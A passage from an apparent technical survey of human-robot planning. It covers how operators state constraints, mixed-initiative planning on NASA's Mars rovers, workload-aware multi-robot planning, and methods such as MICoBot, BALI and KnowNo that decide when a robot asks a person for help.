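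People's own plans had even lower costs in the same five cases. In the numerical flight problem, their strategies closed less than a quarter of the gap between the planner's cost and their own. A sentence or two of strategy evidently captured only part of what people had worked out. Six of the 72 plans that people wrote broke a rule or missed a goal, yet the strategies behind them still helped the planner find lower-cost plans.

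The strategies also made the planner's output more like what people had planned. In the numerical flight problem, the share of a person's actions that appeared in the planner's version rose from 12% to 24%, and it rose at least slightly in every other case. This is consistent with the worry about declarative constraints, because a loose constraint may bring a plan closer to the operator's idea than no constraint would but still leave it far from that idea.

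Experts had to encode the strategies by hand. They took about 3 minutes per strategy and could encode only 53 of the 72. The others were too vague, such as "pass by any bottlenecks" in a problem that did not define a bottleneck. For 15 of the 53, the experimenters had to add new variables to the planner's model, for instance to count how often a satellite calibrated its instruments. Operators in the surveillance study could not change the model in this way. Automatic translation can now replace much of this manual work, but a language model may write a formula for a strategy that an experimenter could set aside as too vague.

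### Can people foresee what a constraint permits?

An operator who sees the new plan can judge it. But a constraint that stays in force during replanning also shapes plans that nobody has seen yet. To rely on the constraint, the operator has to know whether a bad plan could satisfy it.

Siu, Leahy and Mann's *STL* (2023) tested whether people can tell if a specification guarantees a successful plan. The 62 participants included members of the public and people with experience of formal methods, the use of mathematical logic to specify and check systems. The specifications were in signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL that can include time limits and numerical thresholds. Each participant judged 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid. Each case showed the starting positions and a specification for the blue team's movements. Participants decided whether every plan that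 met the specification would win, whether some of those plans could lose, or whether no plan could meet it.

Participants answered 45% of the cases correctly. Half of the specifications guaranteed a win, so someone who always gave that answer would have scored about 50%.

People approved specifications too readily. They made more correct than incorrect judgments when a specification guaranteed a win, but the reverse was true when it allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked for one winning plan and stopped once they found it. This habit would be dangerous in an operator, who could approve a specification that permits failure.

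Neither plain language nor expertise solved the problem. Participants saw the rules as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree. They preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. Those with more experience of formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were very confident, and equally so whether they were right or wrong. These results are a problem for systems that translate a formula back into English and ask the operator to approve it, because an operator can understand each sentence without foreseeing every plan the sentences allow.

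Judging a single plan seems to be easier. Siu and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment by Greenman and others, in which students and researchers who knew LTL decided whether a single sequence of events satisfied a formula. The LTL group was right more often than the capture-the-flag participants, but it also had more training and only two answers to choose from.

It seems natural, then, to have people work through examples. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, tried this with 55 people and a similar game. One group only read the specifications. Two other groups had to draw three winning routes for the robot before approving a specification, or one losing route before rejecting it. For one of these groups, the software checked that each route met the specification.

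| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Read the specification only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew routes | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew routes, with software checks | 67% | 40 minutes |

Every group did better than the 50% expected from guessing, but the differences in accuracy between the groups were not significant. Drawing routes took almost twice as long and brought no clear benefit. The figures leave out eight people who had stopped making a real effort.

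The routes help explain why. When a specification allowed a loss, people who wrongly approved it had often drawn routes that satisfied it. They understood the rules well enough to find winning routes, but finding winning routes doesn't prove that every allowed route wins. The same mistake is possible with the formula F(photoA ∧ F photoB) from the previous section, which lets the drone photograph B first. An operator who wants to forbid that could draw three flights that photograph A and then B, find that all three satisfy the formula, and approve it.

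A more useful example would be a plan that satisfies the constraints but that the operator would reject. One participant looked for such plans by imagining that the robot was trying to get caught. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could generate plans that only just satisfy a specification and show them to the operator, but they have not tested this. In both of their experiments, people checked someone else's rules for an abstract game. Operators may understand their own rules better, or they may be even less inclined to look for faults in them.

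### Expectations that people never state

Some gaps in a set of constraints are hard to find because the operator didn't realize anything needed to be said. Leahy and Siu (2024), in *Tell Me What You Want (What You Really, Really Want)*, point out that people leave much of an instruction to shared experience. Someone fetching an object who sees a sleeping baby will move quietly without being told. Someone asked for milk will look for a refrigerator, or for a kitchen if there is no refrigerator nearby. A designer must build this knowledge into a robot, or an operator must state it.

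Leahy and Siu draw on psychology and the social sciences to list what most people expect of each other. People expect others to move efficiently towards their goals, to adjust when conditions change, and to look at the object they are about to use. They also take unusual speed as a sign of urgency. A robot can satisfy every written constraint and still break several of these expectations. For example, a drone that always searches the most probable place next may cross the same valley repeatedly. An operator who expects an efficient route may mistake this for a fault.

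The operator may also have relied on an unstated assumption to keep the plan safe. Someone who forbids the cells over a runway might assume that no sensible pilot would hover just outside them. Unless a designer has built that assumption into the model, the planner will use the neighbouring cells whenever they give the best score.

Asking experts to list their expectations only partly solves the problem, because practice makes much of their knowledge automatic and they tend to leave it out. Leahy and Siu therefore recommend watching experts at work as well as interviewing them. Designers would then fill in a grid with people's expectations along one side and the parts of the robot along the other. Where an expectation conflicts with a part, designers could change the robot or warn its users and explain why. Leahy and Siu offer theoretical arguments for this method but have not yet tested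 it on a real design project.

### When people enter constraints themselves

In the studies by Singh and Kim, people communicated with the planner through an expert. More recent systems remove the expert, and *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) lists several ways to do this: a restricted form of English, a graphical interface, automatic translation of ordinary language, and software that learns rules from examples of good and bad behaviour. The closest tests of people typing their own hard and soft constraints come from everyday planning, not robotics.

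In *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025), 12 people planned with a language model. The software extracted rules from each person's request, translated them into LTL and showed them to the person in English for correction. Participants could then use a slider to set how strictly the software applied each rule. They rated the results and their experience more highly with these features, but they had trouble choosing a slider value and understanding its effect. This is unsurprising, since a user who has not seen the alternative plans has little basis for deciding how strict a rule should be.

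For their next system, the researchers replaced the slider with a choice between "hard" and "soft" constraints. In *U-Define*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it with 12 people who planned a holiday, a wedding or a dinner party. A language model wrote the plans. A model checker, software that tests a plan against logical rules, looked for broken hard constraints, and a second language model rated how well each plan met the soft ones. Participants found the system more useful and satisfying than a version with no constraints, and they needed fewer rounds of corrections. Nine of them began with hard constraints and added preferences later. Five turned a soft constraint into a hard one after seeing a plan that did not follow it, so seeing the plan helped them decide how strict to be.

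Six participants were frustrated because the software had misinterpreted a hard constraint or overlooked a violation, and one called a single missed rule "a deal breaker". Lee and colleagues examined 36 of the participants' rules and found that four of the translations had lost a logical connection. For example, a rule that the cook must get a snack during cooking became a formula that required a snack at any time. Some errors got through even though the software translated each rule back into English for approval. Checking a plan also took about 3 minutes, which discouraged people who had only hard constraints from experimenting.

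Six professionals, including a construction superintendent with 32 years of experience, then tried the system on their own work. They quickly wrote hard constraints for regulations, budgets and deadlines, but found preferences harder to put into words and often left that section blank. If a robot operator did the same, the planner would make every trade-off using its own scoring.

*U-Define* had only 18 participants across its two studies and relied mainly on ratings, so it is better evidence that people like entering constraints than that they enter good ones. In *SHRIMP* (Schroder, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 35 participants described a kitchen task, such as clearing a table, to a real robot with two arms. A language model turned the description into a list of steps. Participants could reorder the steps, edit details such as a gripper's position, and watch the result in a simulation before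 the robot moved. They felt more in control, and found the robot easier to understand, than with a version that hid the steps. Editing steps is closer to writing control constraints than declarative ones, and it suits a short task at a table better than a long mission for several drones.

Drones can also follow instructions written in ordinary language. In *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation* (2026), software translated an instruction to search three areas within 60 seconds while avoiding all no-fly zones, and a real drone carried it out. This was a single, clearly worded instruction, and operators in a hurry may write less precise ones.

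Singh and colleagues expected people to fix their constraints if they could see the resulting plans. *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025) supports this expectation for a search-and-rescue mission with a swarm of drones. Operators gave instructions through a language model, reviewed the first plans and made brief corrections. The software then replanned successfully in 97% of the cases the operators had flagged.

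## How do people and planners build a plan together?

In mixed-initiative planning, the operator sees a draft of the plan and can change it before the robot acts. Constraints written in advance often lead to plans that the operator did not expect, and a draft gives the operator a chance to notice. In the hiker search, one round might go like this:

1. *Propose.* The planner has drone 1 search the ridge from 10:00 to 10:30 and then recharge. Drone 2 will use the same charging pad at 11:30.
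2. *Inspect.* The operator looks at the plan and remembers that fog usually covers the ridge until 11:00.
3. *Edit.* The operator moves the ridge search to 11:00.
4. *Check for conflicts.* The software finds that both drones would now need the pad at 11:30.
5. *Repair.* The software moves drone 2's charging to 12:00 and leaves the rest of the plan alone.
6. *Accept.* The operator approves the plan, or makes another change and starts a new round.

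The operator can also make the first proposal, for example by sketching part of a plan and having the planner complete it.

In a paper from Ferguson, Hayes and Sullivan's *Workshop on Mixed-Initiative Planning and Scheduling* (2005), Kirkpatrick, Dilkina and Havens explain that the software can search and check far more combinations than a person can, while the person can supply missing constraints and suggest where to look for a good plan. Sometimes even the model's builders notice a missing rule only when they see a "solution" that breaks it. Kirkpatrick and colleagues also argue that the software has to suit the operator's job. An operator who must justify the plan to others needs help explaining it, and one whose instructions keep changing needs fast revisions.

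In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Rochester built TRAINS, an early system of this kind, to study how a person and a computer could plan rail transport together. The person looked at a map and discussed routes with the software in ordinary English, and the software could point out problems such as delays. TRAINS was a research prototype with a simplified rail network. A decade later, NASA used mixed-initiative planning on a real mission, with software that let people edit a timeline instead of holding a conversation.

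### MAPGEN and the Mars Exploration Rovers

NASA's Mars Exploration Rovers, Spirit and Opportunity, landed in 2004. Staff on Earth sent each rover new commands every Martian day, or sol, which lasts about 24 hours and 40 minutes. After waiting for the latest data, they had 19.5 hours to prepare the commands. Scientists requested more observations than the rover could make, so that none of its time or energy would go unused. An operator then used MAPGEN to turn these requests into a detailed plan that obeyed the mission's safety rules and resource limits.

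Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, who helped to build MAPGEN, describe it in the same workshop volume. They had rejected a system that took in goals and returned a finished plan. The operator had to defend the plan to scientists and engineers at an approval meeting, and early tests showed that operators could not analyse a fully automatic plan in the time available. The builders also could not encode everything that made a plan good, such as which observations the scientists would least mind losing.

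MAPGEN had a list called the "hopper" for requests that were not yet in the plan. Operators could move these requests into the plan in three ways.

| Command | What the operator chose | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| Plan all | Nothing further | Searched for a plan with as many of the requested observations as possible |
| Plan selected goals | A group of observations | Fitted the group into the existing plan |
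| Place selected goals | One activity and an approximate time | Placed the activity as close to that time as the constraints allowed |

The first command produced plans with nearly as many observations as possible, but operators rarely used it. Its plans had no structure that operators could easily explain at the meeting, and they often conflicted with preferences that nobody had encoded. Operators more often added observations in small groups, which let them understand each change as they made it and have a complete plan ready at almost any time.

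To respond quickly, the software limited the search effort for each activity based on the activity's priority. It left out any activity whose search exceeded the limit.

### How MAPGEN kept a plan consistent

MAPGEN treated the start and end of each activity as variables and linked them with constraints of the form

a ≤ tⱼ − tᵢ ≤ b

where tᵢ and tⱼ are two times and a and b are the shortest and longest gaps allowed between them. A set of such constraints is a *simple temporal network*. Software can quickly work out the range of possible values for every time in the network.

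Suppose the rover must take photograph A no earlier than 10:00 and photograph B no later than 12:00, with B between 30 and 60 minutes after A. The rover can then take A at any time from 10:00 to 11:30, and B at any time from 10:30 to 12:00. Each time in these ranges is part of at least one schedule that satisfies all the constraints.

When an operator dragged an activity along the timeline, MAPGEN stopped it at the edges of its allowed range. Bresina and colleagues call this a *constrained move*. For example, if A is at 10:00 and B at 10:45, the operator can drag A to 11:00 but not to 11:45. Once A is at 11:00, B has to be between 11:30 and 12:00. The software would choose 11:30 because it kept the new schedule as close as possible to the existing one, which protected the operator's earlier decisions.

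Some rules allow a choice that a simple temporal network cannot represent. For example, the rover could not move its arm while driving, so the arm work had to come before or after the drive. The planner chose an order and added it as an extra constraint. If it had put the drive first and the operator dragged the drive later, the arm work moved later too. An operator who wanted the opposite order could use a "super-move", which lifted these extra constraints until the move was complete.

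### What operators could not do in MAPGEN

Bresina and colleagues say that the clearest lesson from the mission was the need for better explanations, especially of why an activity would not fit. MAPGEN could display a set of conflicting constraints, which operators found useful when they edited the constraints themselves. While they were building a plan, however, the set could contain hundreds of constraints, including ordering choices that the planner had made without their knowledge. Only the developers used the explanations at that stage.

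The builders later found ways to summarise these sets, typically to about a tenth of their length. But operators also wanted to know what they would have to remove to let the rover drive further, or which parts of a large panorama would still fit, and they couldn't learn that from a list of conflicts.

MAPGEN also handled preferences poorly. A scientist could require a measurement between 10:00 and 15:00 but could not ask for it to be as close to noon as possible. Operators could imitate this by repeatedly tightening and loosening hard constraints, but that took too long. MAPGEN kept the plan consistent at every step, so operators could not break a rule temporarily while they rearranged the plan. They also could not tell the software to leave part of a plan alone.

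These observations come from the builders themselves and include no controlled comparison with planning by hand. But the builders had little reason to exaggerate how rarely people used their most automated command, so that finding is fairly convincing. It suggests that an operator who is responsible for a plan may prefer one that is easier to understand, even if it contains less.

### How NASA plans for Perseverance

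The next rover, Curiosity, did not have an automatic scheduler of this kind. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) reports that people built schedules by hand on NASA's rover missions before Perseverance, except the one that used MAPGEN. For Perseverance, which landed in 2021, NASA introduced a scheduler called Copilot and a companion tool, Crosscheck, that shows why an activity did not fit in the schedule.

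Copilot places activities one at a time in order of priority and never moves one it has already placed. NASA chose this simple method because a similar scheduler would later run on the rover's computer, where it would have several thousand times less computing power than on a laptop. The method can miss a good schedule if one activity takes the only time slot that a lower-priority one could use, but it makes failures easier to explain.

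Crosscheck first finds the earliest step at which the activity no longer fits. It does this by rerunning the scheduler with only the higher-priority half of the preceding activities, then repeatedly halving the range. Next it works out when each constraint would allow the activity. It tests the constraints one at a time, then in pairs, then in threes, until it finds a combination with no time in common. For example, an activity may have to start between 10:00 and 12:00 but depend on another that ends at 13:00. The operator then knows to widen the window or move the other activity.

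With realistic plans, the largest set of conflicting constraints contained three, whereas MAPGEN could display hundreds of constraints. In weekly test sessions, users could usually work out what to change using only Crosscheck's notes. Agrawal and colleagues do not report a formal experiment, and they found that users without a background in scheduling needed training in scheduling terms. Some failures have no single cause. If the battery would run too low, Crosscheck lists the activities that use the most energy, and the operator has to choose among them.

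People still decide much of the plan among themselves. *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up* (2021) describes daily planning for Mars missions as a negotiation in which scientists choose observations, engineers use simulations to work out what is feasible, and the whole team agrees on priorities. The scheduler helps them see more quickly what each choice would rule out.

### Finishing the plan on Mars

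Plans with fixed times waste resources because operators on Earth cannot predict exactly how long an activity will take. They therefore relied on conservative models of duration (Parjan and Gaines, 2024, *In OBP We Trust*). Curiosity's activities were on average 28% shorter than predicted, which left the rover idle until the next scheduled start.

Since 5 October 2023, the Perseverance rover has adjusted its own schedule. *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software* (Connell, Reich and colleagues, 2025) describes how people prepare for this. In a planning tool called COCPIT, they give each activity a window of allowed times and state which other activities it depends on. Copilot produces a likely schedule, Crosscheck explains any failures, and a simulator tests the plan with software based on the rover's own. The rover then receives the activities and their constraints, and its onboard planner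 chooses the exact times. The planner makes a new schedule about once an hour while the rover is awake, and when an activity fails or ends at an unexpected time.

The people who prepare the next plan need to know what the rover did with the last one. Software on Earth uses data from the rover to make a corrected copy of the plan that shows when each activity ran. Castano, Vaquero and colleagues had already studied this problem in *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft* (2021), using mock-ups of tools that would let operators state what they wanted and later reconstruct what a spacecraft had decided.

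NASA gave the onboard planner more freedom in stages. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) reports that the planner could at first change when activities started and how long they lasted, but not their order. Later it could reorder them within the constraints, lengthen drives and add activities that scientists had marked as optional. Managers assured scientists that they would still control the content of their activities and when those activities could happen.

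*Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) reports that the rover had carried out 384 of these plans over 656 sols by 25 September 2025. The onboard planner had made 10,688 schedules in that time, or about 28 for each plan people sent. In an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, 96% of the optional activities ran successfully, adding about 7.7% to the rover's activities. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports that the system has raised the rover's scientific productivity by more than 10%. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) also credits it with reducing wasted time and energy.

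The gains for people are less clear. As of January 2025, preparing a plan took 6.5 hours on average, while the mission had aimed for 5. Connell and colleagues found it harder to win agreement and trust than to write much of the software, and they warn that extra features can add to operators' mental load. The onboard planner can take preferred times into account, which MAPGEN could not, but the mission left this feature switched off. Waldram lists it among several capabilities whose benefits did not justify the cost of testing and introducing them.

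### Routes drafted by a language model

In December 2025, NASA used an AI model, Anthropic's Claude, to draft part of the plan for two rover drives of 210 and 246 metres. Claude used orbital images and data on the slope of the ground to choose waypoints, the places where the rover takes up new instructions. Engineers then tested the commands on a virtual copy of the rover.

NASA describes the routes as planned without input from human route planners, but Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that the engineers made small changes. Images from the ground, which Claude had not seen, showed sand ripples beside a narrow corridor more clearly, so the engineers defined the route there more precisely. Correcting a draft with information it lacked is the usual human contribution to mixed-initiative planning.

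The engineers estimated that this method would halve route-planning time. Two drives are too few to confirm the estimate, and the saving will depend on how long people spend checking each draft. NASA was still testing an AI tool for preparing routes in August 2026, according to *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* (Loupia, 2026).

### Plans that allow for the operator's limits

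A Mars rover has a large staff with hours to plan, but an operator near a team of moving robots may have to supervise all of them at once. A plan that is efficient for the robots may be impossible for that person to follow. *Plan Generation for Multi-Robot Missions Requiring Active Operator Involvement* (Siboulet, Bit-Monnot and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method that treats the operator's attention as a limited resource.

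Their planner estimates the operator's background mental load at each moment t:

load(t) = (weights of the tasks in progress) + (weights of the restrictions in force) + (number of robots on the move)

A restriction here is a place that certain robots must avoid for a time. The designers give each task and restriction a weight and set a maximum load, which the plan must never exceed. If the maximum is 4, three drones can fly while a fourth robot does a task of weight 1, but if the task has a weight of 2, one of the drones has to wait.

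The planner also assumes that the operator can closely supervise only one thing at a time. Its first priority in scheduling the robots is to let the operator watch as many important tasks as possible. Its second is to let the operator see the robots reach informative places, and its third is to shorten the mission.

Siboulet and colleagues tested the method on a model of a French Army robotics challenge. Two ground robots and three drones had to clear the way for a vehicle carrying the operators, in 13 two-minute tasks. The fastest plan took 970 seconds. The plan that respected the operator's limits took about 2,130 seconds, or 120% longer. Siboulet and colleagues write that this plan reduced the peak workload "by three", which could mean three points on their scale or a factor of three.

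The method is based on feedback from two teams in the challenge, where operators could not do their most important work with existing planners. Overloaded operators tended to abandon the other robots until they had dealt with the critical task. Nobody has yet tested the new plans in the field, so it is unclear whether they would prevent this. The measure of mental load is also simple. In a search for missing hikers, a mission that takes more than twice as long could lead to deaths.

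The method also took 30 minutes to compute the plan, which is too slow for an operator who wants to try several changes. The planner currently allows for a person's involvement during the mission, but not in building the plan. Siboulet and colleagues would like operators to be able to refine the plan, for instance by assigning a task to a particular robot.

### Negotiating who does each step

In some tasks, the person also does some of the work. In *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) built MICoBot, a household robot that talks with a person to agree on which of them should do each step. The steps and their order are fixed.

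MICoBot estimates how long each step would take the robot, T_R, and the person, T_H. The robot's estimate comes from simulated attempts and includes a large time penalty for each likely failure. The person's estimate assumes success. MICoBot then looks for the division of the remaining steps with the lowest total cost, where

- a step done by the robot costs T_R
- a step done by the person costs α × T_H / p

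The factor α sets how much more a minute of the person's time matters than a minute of the robot's. The probability p is MICoBot's estimate that the person will agree to help, which a language model infers from the tone of the conversation so far. (Yu and colleagues write the same problem as maximising a sum of negative values.)

Suppose a step would take the robot 60 seconds and the person 15, and α is 2. If the person seems willing, with p = 0.9, the person's weighted time is 2 × 15 / 0.9 ≈ 33 seconds, so the robot asks for help. If the person seems reluctant, with p = 0.4, the weighted time rises to 75 seconds and the robot does the step itself. But if the robot is almost certain to fail and its expected time is 300 seconds, it will ask even the reluctant person.

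MICoBot turns the person's requests into constraints on how the work is divided. If no division can satisfy them all, it drops the most recent one and explains what the robot cannot do. In one trial, a participant told the robot to fetch scissors and open a package with them. The robot agreed to fetch the scissors but said it could not use them, so the participant offered to open the package.

Yu and colleagues tested MICoBot with 18 people in a mock apartment, six on each of three tasks. Each person also worked with a comparison system, in which a language model divided up the steps. The order of the two systems was random.

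| Task | Steps only a person could do | Success with MICoBot | Success with comparison system | Steps done by the person, MICoBot | Steps done by the person, comparison system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a package and pour it into a bowl | 1 of 5 | 100% | 83% | 27% | 29% |
| Assemble a toy car | 4 of 8 | 67% | 0% | 60% | 5% |
| Pack a gift box | 3 of 8 | 67% | 0% | 35% | 21% |

Overall, MICoBot succeeded in 78% of trials and the comparison system in 28%. People did 40% of the steps with MICoBot and 18% with the comparison system, yet 78% of them preferred MICoBot. They apparently minded the extra work less than a robot that said it would do things it could not do.

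Some of MICoBot's advantage in this comparison must come from knowing the robot's limits rather than from negotiation. The other system had a list of the robot's skills but no estimates of how often they would succeed, so it kept giving the robot impossible steps. Simulations with artificial partners separate the two effects better. MICoBot did much worse when only the partner could start a conversation, because the robot could not ask for help, but just slightly worse than the full version when only the robot could start one. Most of the benefit of dialogue in these tasks therefore seems to come from letting the robot ask for help.

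MICoBot also struggled when the person wanted to discuss how to do a step. One participant offered to straighten some tissue paper if the robot would lift a toy car out of the way, but the robot replied by asking for help with the lid. MICoBot could not act on such detailed advice, and its design does not allow a person and a robot to work on a step together.

### Can one person plan with many robots?

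Close dialogue with every robot would take so much of an operator's time and attention that one person could manage fewer robots. MICoBot made an average of 2.9 requests for help per trial of 20 to 30 minutes. At that rate, ten such robots would make about one request a minute, and the operator might need several exchanges to settle each one.

One reply to this objection is that people can plan for the team as a whole. An operator can tell a group of drones to search the valley before the ridge and let the planner assign the drones. Participants in Singh and colleagues' study gave a drone team constraints this way, and Hardin and Goodrich proposed mixed initiative specifically for managing large teams. The number of conversations then need not grow with the number of robots. But a single change can affect many robots at once, so the software has more to explain. Even for one rover, MAPGEN's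 explanations could run to hundreds of constraints.

People can also concentrate on selected decisions. MICoBot groups small steps into larger ones and discusses the details only when necessary. Siboulet and colleagues' planner chooses which tasks the operator should supervise and spaces them out. On Perseverance, people decide what the rover should do and when it may do it, and the onboard planner handles the changes in timing that follow.

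Perseverance is the best evidence that this division of decisions can work for years, but it is weak evidence that one person could manage many robots, because more than 150 staff trained to use the system with a single rover. The mission also had time to learn which decisions it could safely leave to the software. An operator with a new team of robots may not know this, and if the software chooses badly which decisions to show the operator, it may leave out the one that most needs a person.

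## How does a robot decide when to ask for help?

The basic rule for a robot that relies on on-demand intervention is to ask for help when the loss an answer is expected to prevent outweighs the interruption to the operator and the delay combined. To apply this rule, the robot needs good estimates, above all of how likely it is to be wrong.

### Comparing the costs

Suppose a drone in the hiker search reaches a fork in a valley and has to pick a branch. Its guess is right 80% of the time, and a wrong guess wastes 50 minutes. The operator is right 95% of the time but takes 2 minutes to answer, and the drone hovers while it waits.

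| Choice | Expected loss from mistakes | Answering | Waiting | Total cost in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act alone | 0.20 × 50 = 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Ask, with a 4-minute wait | 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 | 2 | 4 | 8.5 |
| Ask, with a 28-minute wait | 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 | 2 | 28 | 32.5 |

Asking for help reduces the expected loss from mistakes by 7.5 minutes, and the operator takes 2 minutes to answer, so the drone should ask only if the expected wait is less than 5.5 minutes. The wait depends largely on how many other robots need the operator, so some robots don't join a long queue.

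This calculation values the operator's time and the drone's time equally. If a minute of the operator's time matters three times as much, answering counts as 6 and asking counts as 12.5 even with the short wait, so the drone should act alone.

People also give answers that are no use. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, include this possibility in a rule for a simulated robot arm that has just failed at a task. The arm has to diagnose the cause before it can choose a repair. The right repair costs 1 unit, a wrong one costs 11 because the arm must undo it and start again, and a question costs 3. A simulated person names the true cause 80% of the time, gives an unhelpful reply 15% of the time and names a wrong cause 5% of the time. After an unhelpful reply, the arm falls back on its own diagnosis. If p is the probability that this diagnosis is right, the expected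 costs are:

- acting: 1 × p + 11 × (1 − p) = 11 − 10p
- asking: 3 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.15 × (11 − 10p) + 0.05 × 11 = 6 − 1.5p

Acting and asking cost the same when p, the arm's chance of being right, is about 0.59. An arm that is right 40% of the time should ask, because acting costs 7.0 and asking costs 5.4. At 80% it should act, because acting costs 3.0 and asking costs 4.8. The threshold depends heavily on the cost of a question. If a question costs 1, the arm should ask whenever its accuracy is below 82%. If a question costs 6, it should ask only below 24%, and if a question costs 10, it should never ask.

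### Detecting and diagnosing a failure

An obvious time for a robot to ask for help is when it detects a failure, such as an object slipping from its gripper or an object it cannot find. But to apply the rule, the robot also needs p, which depends on how much its sensors reveal about the cause of the failure.

To measure this, Pathak and Krishna created thousands of failures with known causes in a simulator and trained software to identify the cause from each sensor's data. When the arm could not find an object, software using camera images identified the cause 91% of the time. When the arm dropped an object, the best image-based software was right only 55% of the time, while software using force measurements from the wrist and gripper was right 99% of the time. A weak grip, a heavy object and a slippery surface can all look the same in a picture. Part of this difference comes from the simulator,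 which did not show some cues that a real camera might capture, such as an arm sagging under a heavy load.

A robot that cannot diagnose a failure from its camera may be able to use force data instead, which is less burdensome than asking a person. Pathak and Krishna gave the force data, as ten lines of text, to six fairly small vision-language models (AI models that take both images and text). Four of them did better than always guessing the most common cause, although the best was right only 54% of the time. When asking a person carried a high penalty, consulting the force data was the best choice for four of the models.

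### Choosing a question that narrows the options

Sometimes nothing has failed, but the robot is unsure what the person wants. It then needs to know how much a question would reduce its uncertainty. A common measure of uncertainty is *entropy*:

H = −Σ p(g) log₂ p(g)

where p(g) is the probability of goal g and the sum covers all the possible goals. Four equally likely goals have an entropy of 2 bits, and a single certain goal has an entropy of 0. The *expected information gain* of a question is the present entropy minus the average entropy after the answer. If the answer will rule out two of the four goals, 1 bit remains, so the question gains 1 bit. If all four goals would lead to the same answer, it gains nothing.

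*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes BALI, a system for a robot that helps a person cook. BALI uses what the person says and does to infer which dish they are making. When it needs to ask, it picks the question with the highest expected information gain. For instance, "Should the dish be warm or chilled?" distinguishes oatmeal from a fruit parfait.

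BALI also puts a price on interrupting. The price is highest just after a question and falls steadily to a minimum as time passes. The robot asks when

H > C(t) × log₂ n

where C(t) is the present price and n is the number of possible goals. Since log₂ n is the highest entropy that n goals can have, the rule compares the price with uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the price falls from 1 to 0.2 over ten steps, and the robot gives one dish a probability of 90% and another 10%. Its uncertainty is 0.47. The price is still 0.52 six steps after the last question, but 0.44 after seven, so the robot asks at the seventh step if it is still as unsure.

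BALI's formula for when to ask uses the robot's total uncertainty, and the expected information gain only determines which question the robot asks. A very uncertain robot could therefore interrupt someone with a question that settles little, even though Ghose and colleagues describe BALI as asking only when the expected information outweighs the interruption. BALI also treats all possible answers as equally likely, which can make a question about one unlikely dish seem more useful than it is.

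In 967 simulated trials averaging about 23 steps, the robot asked 1.9 questions per trial. Without questions, it made 4.9 mistakes per trial and ranked the right dish first 57.5% of the time. With questions, it made 4.1 mistakes and ranked the right dish first 75.2% of the time using a small language model, or 3.1 mistakes and 78.9% using a larger one. The best competing method made 11.4 mistakes per trial.

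The simulated cooks never made mistakes or changed their minds, and the designers chose the penalty for an interruption without measuring it. They tested a real robot in three trials with members of the research group. The robot took 12 to 14 seconds to compute each step, and the interruption penalty does not include this delay.

### KnowNo and conformal prediction

A planner based on a language model can report how confident it is in each possible action, but these figures are often wrong. *Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that corrects for this by using the model's record on earlier examples. It gives the robot a set of options and controls how often the true answer falls outside the set. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, were the first to use it with language-model planners. Their system, KnowNo, works like this when someone tells a robot to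 put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are two bowls on the counter:

1. The language model lists up to four possible actions, such as using the plastic bowl or the metal one. The software adds "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a confidence score.
3. The software keeps every option whose score reaches a fixed threshold.
4. If one option remains, the robot acts. Otherwise it shows the person the remaining options and asks which is right.

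The threshold comes from a calibration set of example tasks for which people have marked the right answer. For each example, the software records an error score of 1 minus the model's confidence in the right answer. Suppose there are 19 examples and the designer wants the options the robot keeps to include the right answer 85% of the time. The software sorts the 19 error scores from lowest to highest and takes the 17th. If that score is 0.75, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.25. It would ask for help if its confidence were 0.55 in one bowl and 0.35 in another, but act if the values were 0.80 and 0.15, because only one option would remain.

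If the new task comes from the same source as the 19 examples, its error score is equally likely to fall in any of 20 positions among theirs, so it has a 17 in 20 chance (85%) of being no higher than the 17th lowest. This holds even if the model's confidence is inaccurate. A poor model gets a lower threshold, which leaves more options in each set, so the robot asks for help more often. In one of the KnowNo tests, a weaker language model reached the same target as a stronger one but needed help on 86% of tasks, compared with 67% for the stronger model.

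For a plan with several steps, KnowNo uses the model's lowest confidence in a correct action across all of them, because the steps affect one another and the software cannot treat them as separate examples.

The guarantee holds only on average and assumes that new tasks resemble the calibration tasks, as the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes. KnowNo also assumes that the person answers correctly and that the robot can carry out the chosen action.

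A robot can also meet its target on average and still have a high error rate when it acts without asking. Suppose a robot asks about 67 of 100 tasks and always includes the right option. It could get 15 of the other 33 wrong, nearly half, and still meet an 85% target. An operator who sees only the requests would not see those mistakes.

### Success and help rates since KnowNo

Later researchers have tried to reduce the number of requests or to make the guarantee fit robots better.

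In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) trained a small language model to produce sets with a single option, but only when the set already contained the right one. The robot moved through a simulated grid and handled objects. With a 95% target, the share of steps that needed help fell from 12.7% after ordinary training to 9.7%, while success stayed at 98.7%. The share of missions completed without any help rose from 41.2% to 49.8%.

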